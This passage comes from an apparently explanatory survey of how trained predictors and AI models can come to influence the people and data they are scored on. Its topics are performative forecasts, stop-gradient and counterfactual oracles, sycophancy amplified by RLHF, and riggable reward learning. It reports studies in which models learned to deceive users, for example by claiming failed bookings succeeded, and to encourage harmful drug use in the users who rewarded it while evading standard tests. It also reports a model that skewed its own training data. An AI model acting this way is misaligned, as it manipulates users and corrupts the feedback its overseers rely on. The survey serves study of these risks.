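Retraining can also fail to reach a fixed point that exists. Suppose that near 0.5 the public overreacts against the forecast, so that f(p) = 0.5 − 1.2(p − 0.5). A predictor that starts at 0.6 and adopts each observed frequency as its next forecast goes to 0.38, then 0.644, then 0.327, moving further from 0.5 each time. Smaller steps solve this. If the predictor moves only a fifth of the way towards the observed frequency each time, it goes to 0.556, 0.531 and 0.518, and settles at 0.5.

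### Stopping the gradient

Most models learn in small steps like these, by following a gradient. Programmers can remove the reward for influence, G′(p)f′(p), from the gradient of S(p, f(p)) with a "stop-gradient" instruction, which makes the software treat f(p) as a constant and leaves only the term that rewards accuracy. In the worked case, the full gradient at a forecast of 0.6 is 0.05, which raises the forecast, while the gradient with the stop-gradient instruction is zero.

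Ordinary supervised training stops the gradient by default, because it treats the outcome as a plain number and doesn't record how that number depended on the prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average update is then exactly the stopped gradient.

They also warn that this depends on the training algorithm. Policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, try different reports and make the high-scoring ones more frequent. The scores already include each report's effect on the outcome, so these methods move towards 0.65 without needing a formula for f. Q-learning, which estimates the score of each possible report and picks the highest, also reaches 0.65. Two developers could therefore use the same scoring rule on the same events and get different forecasts because they used different training algorithms.

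### Regret and small traders

Two other ways of judging forecasts also hold the target fixed. One is regret, a measure from the theory of online learning, which is the total score a learner lost by not following the best available adviser. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the learner with an adviser who knows the true probability that results from each forecast but doesn't know the outcome and can't affect it. If the learner always reports 0.65 and the resulting true probability is 0.6125, the adviser would score 0.0014 more per forecast, so the learner's regret keeps growing.

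They prove, under some continuity conditions, that the average regret falls to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does. The forecasts don't have to converge, and could keep moving between several fixed points. The result depends on how we define regret. If we scored the adviser on the outcomes its own advice would have caused, 0.65 would be the best advice, and a learner whose average regret falls to zero would end up reporting it.

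The other approach is a market in which no trader has much influence on the published forecast. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, that forecast is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital, and a proper scoring rule is applied to each trader's own forecast. A trader with a tenth of the capital takes the full score penalty for a misreport but moves the published forecast by only a tenth as much. In the worked case, a single trader reports 0.65, ten traders with equal capital each report 0.603, and a hundred each report 0.6003.

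The published average may be wrong if it includes a rich trader's misreport, even though the small traders' own forecasts stay accurate. Many copies of one AI would act like a single rich trader if they coordinated their reports.

### Which fixed point training finds

None of these methods favours the most predictable fixed point, but they don't favour the best one either. In the bank run example, where forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate, retraining moves any forecast below 0.6 to 0.1 and any forecast above 0.6 to 0.9. An AI whose first estimate was 0.7 would end up making a run very likely and forecasting it accurately, and depositors would lose as much as if the AI had aimed for a run.

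Perdomo and colleagues describe a similar problem in lending. A bank that judges an applicant risky charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. A stable model of these defaults looks reliable, and further retraining won't change it.

A designer who knows that bank runs are bad could start the AI at a low forecast. This requires the same knowledge as choosing a scoring rule that favours the lowest fixed point. It is also less reliable, because a few unlucky samples could push a forecast from 0.58 to above 0.6.

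Conditional forecasts avoid the problem when the target is forecast-invariant, because such a target has only one correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of retraining then produces a forecast that is correct, stable, and optimal if we measure performance by the divergence. Their theorem assumes that every action keeps some chance of being taken, that the model can express the true probabilities, and in effect that data are unlimited.

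The assumption about actions is essential. In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose a new predictor starts with forecasts of 0.2 for action 1, whose true chance of success is 0.5, and 0.25 for action 2. If the decision maker runs a lottery that picks action 1 one time in twenty, those trials succeed half the time and the next forecast is 0.5. Without the lottery, the decision maker never tries action 1, so retraining never corrects the 0.2 forecast. The decision maker keeps taking the worse action while the predictor's record looks perfect. A bad first guess is enough to produce this outcome, which required the expert to lie in the original example.

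### How the incentive can return

A training algorithm that ignores influence can still be part of a process that rewards it. Developers usually train several models and keep the one that performs best, and if each model has its own users, a model can perform better by influencing them. In the worked case, a model that reports 0.65 scores on average 0.00125 higher than one that reports 0.6. Developers would need about 20,000 forecasts from each model before that difference was as large as its typical random error. Larger effects are much easier to select for. The software assistant gains 0.16 per forecast by pushing its users from 0.5 to 0.9, and thirty forecasts from each model would usually be enough to distinguish it from one that leaves its users alone.

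In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an automated search compares learning algorithms by their total scores. This favours algorithms that maximise S(p, f(p)), even if each candidate was supposed to stop the gradient. Developers can avoid this by scoring all the models on the same events, where the model that reports 0.65 scores worse than the one that reports 0.6, whichever forecast the developers publish. Hudson's competing predictors rely on the same comparison.

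The trained model might also do the searching itself. A capable model could work out how people will react and choose the report with the highest expected score, because training changes a model's weights but doesn't determine how it arrives at its predictions. In the worked case, training would counteract this, because each update would lower the report of 0.65 towards the observed frequency.

In the bank run example, the model might compute that 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate and choose 0.9. The stopped gradient is then zero, so training doesn't change that choice, whatever the model's reason for it.

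Training on historical records provides even less correction. The model's predictions can't affect events that have already happened, so a model that reports its best estimate and a model that maximises its score make identical predictions. Their predictions differ only after deployment, when people start reading them. Oesterheld and colleagues caution that a model may pursue a different objective in new situations even if it was trained with the right incentives.

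### Experiments on hidden incentives

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of selection in small environments where a learner could gain later by giving something up now. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

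In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss was the squared error. The best prediction for both was 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removed all the randomness from the first number in the next round. Such a prediction raised the expected loss by at least 0.25 in the current round and lowered it in the next.

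The other test was a prisoner's dilemma that a learner played against its own previous move. Defecting raised its reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowered it by 1 in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to value only the current reward, so the intended behavior was to defect.

The learners passed both tests almost every time without selection, but often failed with population-based training, especially in large populations and with frequent selection. They could fail even when selection happened after every round and so rewarded only the current round. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to have a higher reward when the algorithm compares learners.

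Q-learning also failed without selection, ending up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs of the prisoner's dilemma. This happened only with a contrived start, which had a hard-coded first state and an artificial memory of having defected. With an ordinary start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefits the next one. It reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was populations of ten with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

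A third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

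Recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate changed their users more with selection than equally accurate ones did without it, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the extra change. Below 60 per cent, selection was associated with less change. Context swapping didn't help here. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this environment because the copies diverge and then need different recommendations.

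Krueger and colleagues built the changes in users into their simulation, so the experiment can't show how strongly real recommenders affect people. It does show that developers can increase such effects by changing only how they select models, even if they keep the same measure of accuracy.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stopping the gradient hides the predictor's influence from the training algorithm but doesn't remove it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering AI, is scored only on answers that have no influence because no one sees them. After the AI answers, a random draw occasionally withholds the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the AI gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

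The AI can't know in advance which answers will be randomly withheld, so it does best by answering every question as if nobody will read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams the design as two worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer, so the AI gains nothing by influencing the world where people do.

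Suppose the draw withholds one answer in 100 from readers, and the AI is scored only on those. If it needs 10,000 scored answers to become accurate, it has to answer about a million questions, and people will read 990,000 answers from a partly trained system. Training would be very slow if the questions were about next year's events. Developers could withhold every answer until training is over, but the AI would then be in the same position as a model trained on historical records.

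*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the AI plans with a world model where people never read its answers. Nobody has to withhold the real answers, but the AI's forecasts are only as accurate as the model's predictions of what happens when people get no answer.

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, the same standard that Chan's auditor applies. The outcome can be very different when people do read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70 per cent of its original value plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 without a published prediction made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. The accurate public forecast for that company would have been 10.5, the fixed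 point at which the prediction equals the resulting profit. The network's error on unread answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not.

The oracle therefore misleads an investor who wants to know what the company will earn. In the epidemic example, it would forecast many infections, and the forecast would be wrong because officials read it and imposed distancing. This would not be a problem for the officials, who wanted to know what would happen if they did nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about risks in general, that people ask for such predictions so they can prevent them from coming true.

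Unread answers can also mislead in less obvious ways. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is withheld, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second's answer. An oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if somebody gives the treatment when the answer goes unread, since otherwise there would be no result to score the answer against.

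Selection can bring back the incentive here as well. The answers that people read earn no reward, but they can still change the world in which later questions arise. If developers ran several oracles with separate groups of readers and kept the one with the best scores, they would favour an oracle whose published answers had made its readers more predictable. Giving all the oracles the same readers and the same withheld questions would remove that advantage, because more predictable readers would then help every oracle equally.

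## Do systems trained on human feedback learn to influence it?

A language model trained on human ratings could earn more reward by influencing the ratings or the people who give them. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take a job in another city. The assistant might praise the user's judgement and get a better rating without changing what the user thinks of the job. It might exaggerate the salary, which changes what the user believes. Or, over many conversations, it might lead the user to care more about status and less about living near family, which changes what the user wants.

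In reward learning, the target is what the user wants, and feedback is evidence about it. Flattery makes that evidence misleading, while changing what the user wants changes the target itself. A change in belief is easy to mistake for a change in preference, because someone who learns a new fact may choose differently while still wanting the same things.

### A model that skews its own training data

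In RLHF, the answers that people compare usually come from the model being trained. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show that the model can therefore affect what it is later rewarded for. They modified the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse answers didn't. They then ran ordinary RLHF on it, with GPT-4.1 ranking answers by helpfulness and harmlessness in place of human raters.

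GPT-4.1 had no bias towards the word. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without the word 79 per cent of the time. The training data, however, included only which answer won, not why. In 41 per cent of the training pairs, only the winner contained the word, while in 0.12 per cent only the loser did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36 per cent against 1.3 per cent. The reward model learned to favour the word, and after reinforcement learning the share of answers containing it had risen from 19 to 100 per cent.

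When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer equally good, the word stopped spreading. When they kept the difference in quality but selected answers with outside reward models that penalised the word, it still spread, because the best answers contained it. Training on a reward learned from the skewed comparisons also raised the word's frequency in models that had never had the habit, from 10 to 21 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 11 to 15 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B.

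Selecting the highest-reward answers also amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexism and self-preservation. Reward models designed to resist such errors didn't solve the problem. One of them, InfoRM, kept the word to at most 59 per cent of answers, but its answers beat the original model's only 64 per cent of the time. With another, the answers beat the original model's over 90 per cent of the time, but only after every answer contained the word.

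This experiment measured a change in feedback data that did not involve the raters' beliefs or preferences. The model skewed the data without being rewarded for it, because the researchers had given it this habit before RLHF began. The experiment shows that a model's outputs can redirect its own training, but not that training teaches a model to do this. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the problem arises naturally.

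### When training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when they need correction, might spread in this way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when RLHF makes it more common. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

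Training makes agreement more common exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with the weight e^(βr) across the original model's answers. To check this, we could sample many answers to a question that contains a user's mistake and compare the average weight of answers that agree with that of answers that correct it. If the agreeing answers have the higher average, training will increase agreement. Suppose the original model agrees 20 per cent of the time and agreeing answers always get a reward 1 higher than corrections. Training with β = 1 raises agreement to 40 per cent, and β = 2 raises it to 65 per cent.

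Comparing average rewards is enough when β is small, but a few very high rewards can dominate when β is larger. Suppose every correction earns 0, while one in ten agreeing answers earns 5 and the other nine earn −1. Agreement earns less than correction on average, so it becomes slightly rarer at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 it rises from 20 to 79 per cent of answers.

The rewards come from people's comparisons of answers, and whether the reward model favours agreement depends on the average log-odds that a rater prefers an agreeing answer to a correction. Raters can therefore favour agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favours correction. This would happen if they preferred the agreeing answer with probability 0.6 in nine comparisons out of ten, but with probability 0.01 in the tenth.

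Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each question, they compared 64 answers that agreed with the user with 64 corrections. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30 to 40 per cent of questions. Choosing the highest-reward answer from a larger sample increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The tests did not measure whether the answers affected users.

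Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

(1/β) log(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, or zero if this is negative. In the example where agreement rose to 40 per cent, the penalty is 1, which brings agreement back to 20 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that don't increase agreement, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. They haven't tested it, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

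The remedy needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the designer must know which beliefs are false. The designer can know this for trivia questions but not for preferences. If a user says they would rather live near their family, the designer has no answer key to check whether the assistant should have agreed.

Researchers disagree about how much raters favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human comparisons. The share of comparisons where raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share where they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where the user was right. For false claims about moral and personal matters,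 it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

This weakens the idea that people simply reward flattery, but it is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' results, where correction was also favoured on most questions. A small average effect can include particular questions where agreement is highly rewarded, and training can amplify agreement on those. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the human comparisons, so they couldn't measure how much training would amplify agreement.

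Researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with an AI judge, using pairs of grading instructions in which one emphasised a value such as supportiveness and the other suppressed it. Models agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time when trained with the emphasising instructions and 36.9 per cent when trained with the suppressing ones. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they were likely to encourage sycophancy. Randomly picked values had effects in both directions.

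Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect without further training. When they put a short profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Some sycophancy therefore depends on the information about the user in the prompt, whatever training made the model responsive to it.

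### Training on users' reactions

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will compare its answers, but it has much more about a user who might press a thumbs-up button, because its input includes that user's messages. Researchers first studied the resulting incentives in recommender systems. Simulations by Carroll and colleagues in 2022 and by Kasirzadeh and Evans in 2023 showed that a recommender can get better feedback by influencing its users in harmful ways. An earlier simulation of a news recommender by Krueger and colleagues showed that selecting models for accuracy can speed up changes in users' interests.

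Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extended this question to language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use when users wanted encouragement and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Another setting, which they acknowledge was unrealistic, indirectly rewarded the model for persuading undecided users to do something harmful, and it learned to leave out the risks.

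In one experiment, only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

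These experiments measured what a model will do to get better feedback. In the booking task, the model got it by making the user believe something false, but in the drug-use task, the simulated users already wanted what the model encouraged. The experiments did not measure changes in real people. For evidence from real raters, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, which found that RLHF can teach models to mislead people into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

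Developers have since reported similar problems in live products. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Han and colleagues that learned to predict positive reactions from real users. Training on those predictions improved results in live use but also created pressure to exploit flaws in the reward, which the developers had to balance against helpfulness and safety.

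*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about a chatbot in commercial use, reports that models predicting thumbs-ups were unsuitable as a direct training reward. One reason was that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor learned to give flattery high scores. Another was that users often rated the final answer but not a clarifying question, so the predictor scored long answers above questions about what the user meant. The developers now use these predictions only as an additional score when ranking candidate answers. In both products the problem was in the feedback and could arise without any user changing their mind.

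### Changes in what people believe and want

Experiments show that sycophantic answers can change people's beliefs. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In an experiment from Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of a model. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

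Participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would therefore reward answers that made people surer of themselves. The experiment did not include that training, so it does not show that a model learned to give such answers for the reward.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-term changes. They assigned 1,364 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o (sycophantic, neutral or challenging) or to no AI. The versions differed in their instructions, not their training. Participants assigned an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

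The gap between people's inclination to seek advice from the AI and from friends and family was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70, though they spent about as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

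*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger shift. 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. The researchers assigned conversation topics at random. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 among those assigned non-personal topics.

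These shifts could equally be changes in belief or in preference. Feeling understood by the AI accounted for 59 per cent of the shift in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Shi and colleagues also ran five-minute chats, after which people who had wanted a human partner had a higher opinion of AI's emotional support. People may want understanding as much as before but have changed their minds about where they can find it.

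*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is the clearest test of a lasting change in values. Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot. Only the persuasive chatbot moved their judgements in the intended direction, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants didn't realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The sample was small, and some participants may have changed their judgements because they heard a good argument. Because the chatbot was instructed to persuade, the study shows that a model can shift people's moral judgements but doesn't show that feedback training teaches it to.

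### Incentive or by-product

A model may influence people because its objective rewards influence, or as a by-product of something else, such as a warm tone or a habit picked up from its training text. Removing the reward would help only in the first case. The studies so far either vary what a model is rewarded for or measure changes in real people, but none does both.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What they measured |
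|---|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues | Models whose better answers did or didn't carry a bias | Feedback data and the model's answers |
| Shapira and colleagues | Questions where the reward did or didn't favour agreement | The model's answers |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Instructions to the AI judge | The model's answers |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users who did or didn't reward harmful answers | The model's answers and simulated feedback |
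| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic and non-sycophantic models | Beliefs and intentions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Instructions to one model | Social satisfaction and stated choice of adviser |
| Shi and colleagues | Conversation partners and topics | Beliefs about AI and stated choice of confidant |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Persuasive and control chatbots | Moral judgements |

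Williams and colleagues come closest to separating the two causes. Their model gave harmful encouragement only to the users who rewarded it, which a general habit of agreeing would not explain. But it learned to please users who already wanted encouragement. A model might please people whenever that is rewarded, without learning to change what they want.

A better experiment would reverse the reward for influence and leave everything else the same. Researchers could train copies of one model to talk with users and predict which of two equally good podcasts, A or B, they will choose. Half the copies would get the Brier score, plus a bonus of 1 if the user chooses A. The other half would get the bonus if the user chooses B. As in the software assistant's case, the bonus doesn't change which forecast is best for a given user, but it rewards a copy for pushing users towards the podcast that earns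 it. The users' choices would have to respond to what the model said during training, because training on a fixed dataset wouldn't reward influence.

The researchers would then randomly assign new users to talk to one of the trained copies or to have no conversation. If users chose A more often after talking to copies rewarded for A than after talking to copies rewarded for B, the reward caused the difference. If both kinds of copy moved users towards A by the same amount, that movement was a by-product. If the shares choosing A were 55 and 45 per cent, about 400 users in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also need several separately trained copies under each rule, because training runs differ by chance.

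The researchers could test whether the users' preferences had changed by asking the users what they believed about the podcasts, correcting any mistakes and letting them choose again. A difference that remained after the correction and some weeks later would be much better evidence of a changed preference than a single choice at the end of the conversation. Even a clear result would not show how much ordinary feedback training changes people, because the bonus of 1 rewards influence far more directly than a thumbs-up does. To measure the effect of ordinary training, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with smaller bonuses, down to the size of the advantage that influence brings in real ratings.

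## When can an agent that learns its reward function steer what it learns?

In the chatbot studies, it was hard to tell whether a model had changed what people wanted or only the evidence about what they wanted. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from an explicit rule that turns everything an agent has done and seen into a reward function. With this rule, we can calculate exactly how much the agent gains by steering the reward function it learns.

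In the main example, a child asks one parent for career advice, and the answer determines the child's reward function: R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, or R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is easier, so the child would get a reward of 10 under R_B but only 1 under R_D. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", asking the mother yields 9 more reward than asking the father. Her answer then teaches the child nothing, because the child already knew it and chose the reward function by choosing whom to ask.

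A bot that guards the private part of an online forum could have the same incentive. It earns a reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, and it checks this right by asking for a password. The bot can earn more by telling users the password before it asks. The post *rigging is a form of wireheading* traces such cases to a causal arrow from the AI to what it is supposed to learn about.

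### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Suppose the agent's interaction with the world ends after n actions and observations, which together make up a history h_n. A learning process ρ gives each candidate reward function R a probability after every such history. The average of the candidates, weighted by these probabilities, is

e(h_n) = Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) R

If a parent gives a definite answer, the learned reward function is either R_B or R_D. If the child never asks, it might be the average of R_B and R_D.

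The process is unriggable if, after any partial history h_m, the expected result

Σ P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) e(h_n)

is the same for every policy π. Here ξ is the agent's prior, the probabilities it gives to the environments it might be in. A process that fails this test is riggable.

Another way to state the condition is that e is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. For any action a and the observation o that follows it,

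Σ_o P(o | h_m a, ξ) e(h_m a o) = e(h_m)

A learning process is riggable if the agent can predict that an action will move its estimate towards banking, but not if it merely expects the action to teach it something. A commenter on *why we want unbiased learning processes* asks whether the agent could avoid the problem by acting on its current estimate of the reward function. The reply is that this estimate also depends on the agent's actions.

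Uninfluenceable learning has to meet a stricter condition. As *uninfluenceable agents* explains it, the result must depend only on a fact about the world that the agent doesn't control. Formally, each possible environment μ must come with its own probabilities for the reward functions, P(R | η, μ), such that

P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h_n, ξ)

The agent finds out which environment it is in, and this tells it the reward function.

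The child's rule for learning can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's prior | Average result of asking the mother | Average result of asking the father | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | Half R_B, half R_D | Half R_B, half R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Half R_B, half R_D | Half R_B, half R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
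| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

When the parents agree, either can reveal a fact about the right career, but no such fact exists when they answer independently. In an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother ends up certain of R_B, while one who asks the father ends up certain of R_D. The same environment would therefore have to come with both reward functions.

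Because the classes depend on the prior, better information can make a process riggable. For example, if the parents answer independently but the child can overhear them before choosing whom to ask, the child can sometimes pick the answer.

### Losing reward under every candidate

Suppose that asking the mother costs one point under both reward functions, and that the child still knows what each parent will say.

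| | Reward under R_B | Reward under R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better whichever career is right. But the child will ask the mother, because her answer leads it to learn R_B as its reward function, and it gets 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues say that such an agent sacrifices reward with certainty, since the loss doesn't depend on luck or mistaken beliefs.

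They consider an agent that maximises the expected reward under the function it finally learns. They prove that, if its learning process is unriggable, it never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate reward function. Suppose policy A is certain to beat policy B in this way. For each candidate, we can choose a threshold that A always exceeds and B never reaches. An unriggable process gives both policies the same average reward function, and therefore the same average threshold. A's expected reward is above this average and B's is below it, so B can't be optimal.

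A riggable process does not always make the agent sacrifice reward. Without the one-point penalty for asking the mother, the child's process is still riggable, but the child sacrifices nothing because asking the mother is penalized no more than asking the father. Theorem 7 of the paper states that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another in a way that preserves averages, such as by subtracting one point for asking the mother. Riggability is therefore a flaw in how the agent learns, and the particular reward functions determine whether the agent loses reward because of it.

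The agent has an incentive to ask the mother because R_B gives much more reward than R_D. Regret-based objectives address this difference in scale by subtracting the best reward available under each candidate reward function.

### Learning the opposite lesson

An unriggable learning process can still lead to bad behavior. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white and gets a reward if white wins, or plays black and gets a reward if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because it then gets a reward for losing, which is much easier than beating a serious opponent.

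The condition fails to prevent this because it concerns only the average reward function. The swap doesn't change the average, but it reverses which function goes with which side of the board. An agent could also replace the parent's answer with a random one. If the child could toss a coin and treat the result as a parent's answer, the average would still be half R_B and half R_D. If tossing the coin took even slightly less effort than asking, the child would always toss it instead.

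Theorem 4 nevertheless shows that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, if the set of possible environments is large enough. An agent's expected reward depends only on these averages, so the two processes lead to the same behaviour.

When the parents answer independently, the counterpart gives 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D if both would say "banker", 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B if both would say "doctor", and 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D if they would disagree. If the child asks the mother and she says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected reward function is the average of 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D and 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D. This average is R_B, as in the original process.

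The theorem makes uninfluenceability seem less protective than its definition suggests. The chess process must also have an uninfluenceable counterpart in which the agent still makes the swap. The construction in the proof allows for two separate coins, one that the agent sees if it makes the swap and one that it sees if it doesn't. Swapping then reveals a different fact instead of reversing the meaning of the same one. To rule out the swap, a designer has to specify which facts should determine the reward function, not just require that they be outside the agent's control.

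### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues also built the parent example as a small grid and trained agents on it with Q-learning, 1,000 times for each setup. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. The square to the north holds money, worth 10 under R_B, and the square to the south holds a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1 under both functions. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, its reward function is an equal mixture of R_B and R_D.

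They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose reward function is whatever the mother would say, whether or not the agent visits her. They calculated the "true" rewards in the table by taking the mother's answer as correct in every case.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent's best policy | Its own estimate of its reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
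| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, with either answer equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it, because her answer counts only once she has given it. The trip reduces the agent's reward by 0.4 under both reward functions, so it sacrifices reward with certainty.

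In the second row, the agent does best by not asking. If it asked the father, it would learn R_D and could get at most 0.7. If it asks neither parent, it keeps the equal mixture, under which the money is worth 5. It therefore takes the money and calculates its reward as 4.9, although it knows that either parent would have told it to be a doctor. Under R_D the money is worth nothing, so its true reward is −0.1, the penalty for the move.

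The third row shows how an agent can lose reward when its learning process is unriggable but influenceable. The agent asks the father because he is nearer, and expects a reward of 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, an average of 5.2. Half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and the agent's actual reward is then −0.3, which lowers its average to 2.45.

The comparison depends on treating the mother as correct. If the father were correct, the standard agent's 5.2 would be its true reward, while the counterfactual agent would average 2.25. The runs confirm that simple learning agents find the manipulative policies the theory predicts, but they can't show that a counterfactual agent learns the right thing, because its designers chose the parent.

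### Learning what would have happened

The counterfactual agent is a general solution to the problem of an agent influencing what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with a reward function written on paper inside an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximise whatever somebody wrote there an hour ago, it can only find out what was written. If we tell it to maximise whatever will be written there in an hour, it can write a reward function that is easy to maximise. We tell the counterfactual agent to maximise what would have been written there in an hour if nobody had switched it on. It can still write on the paper, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

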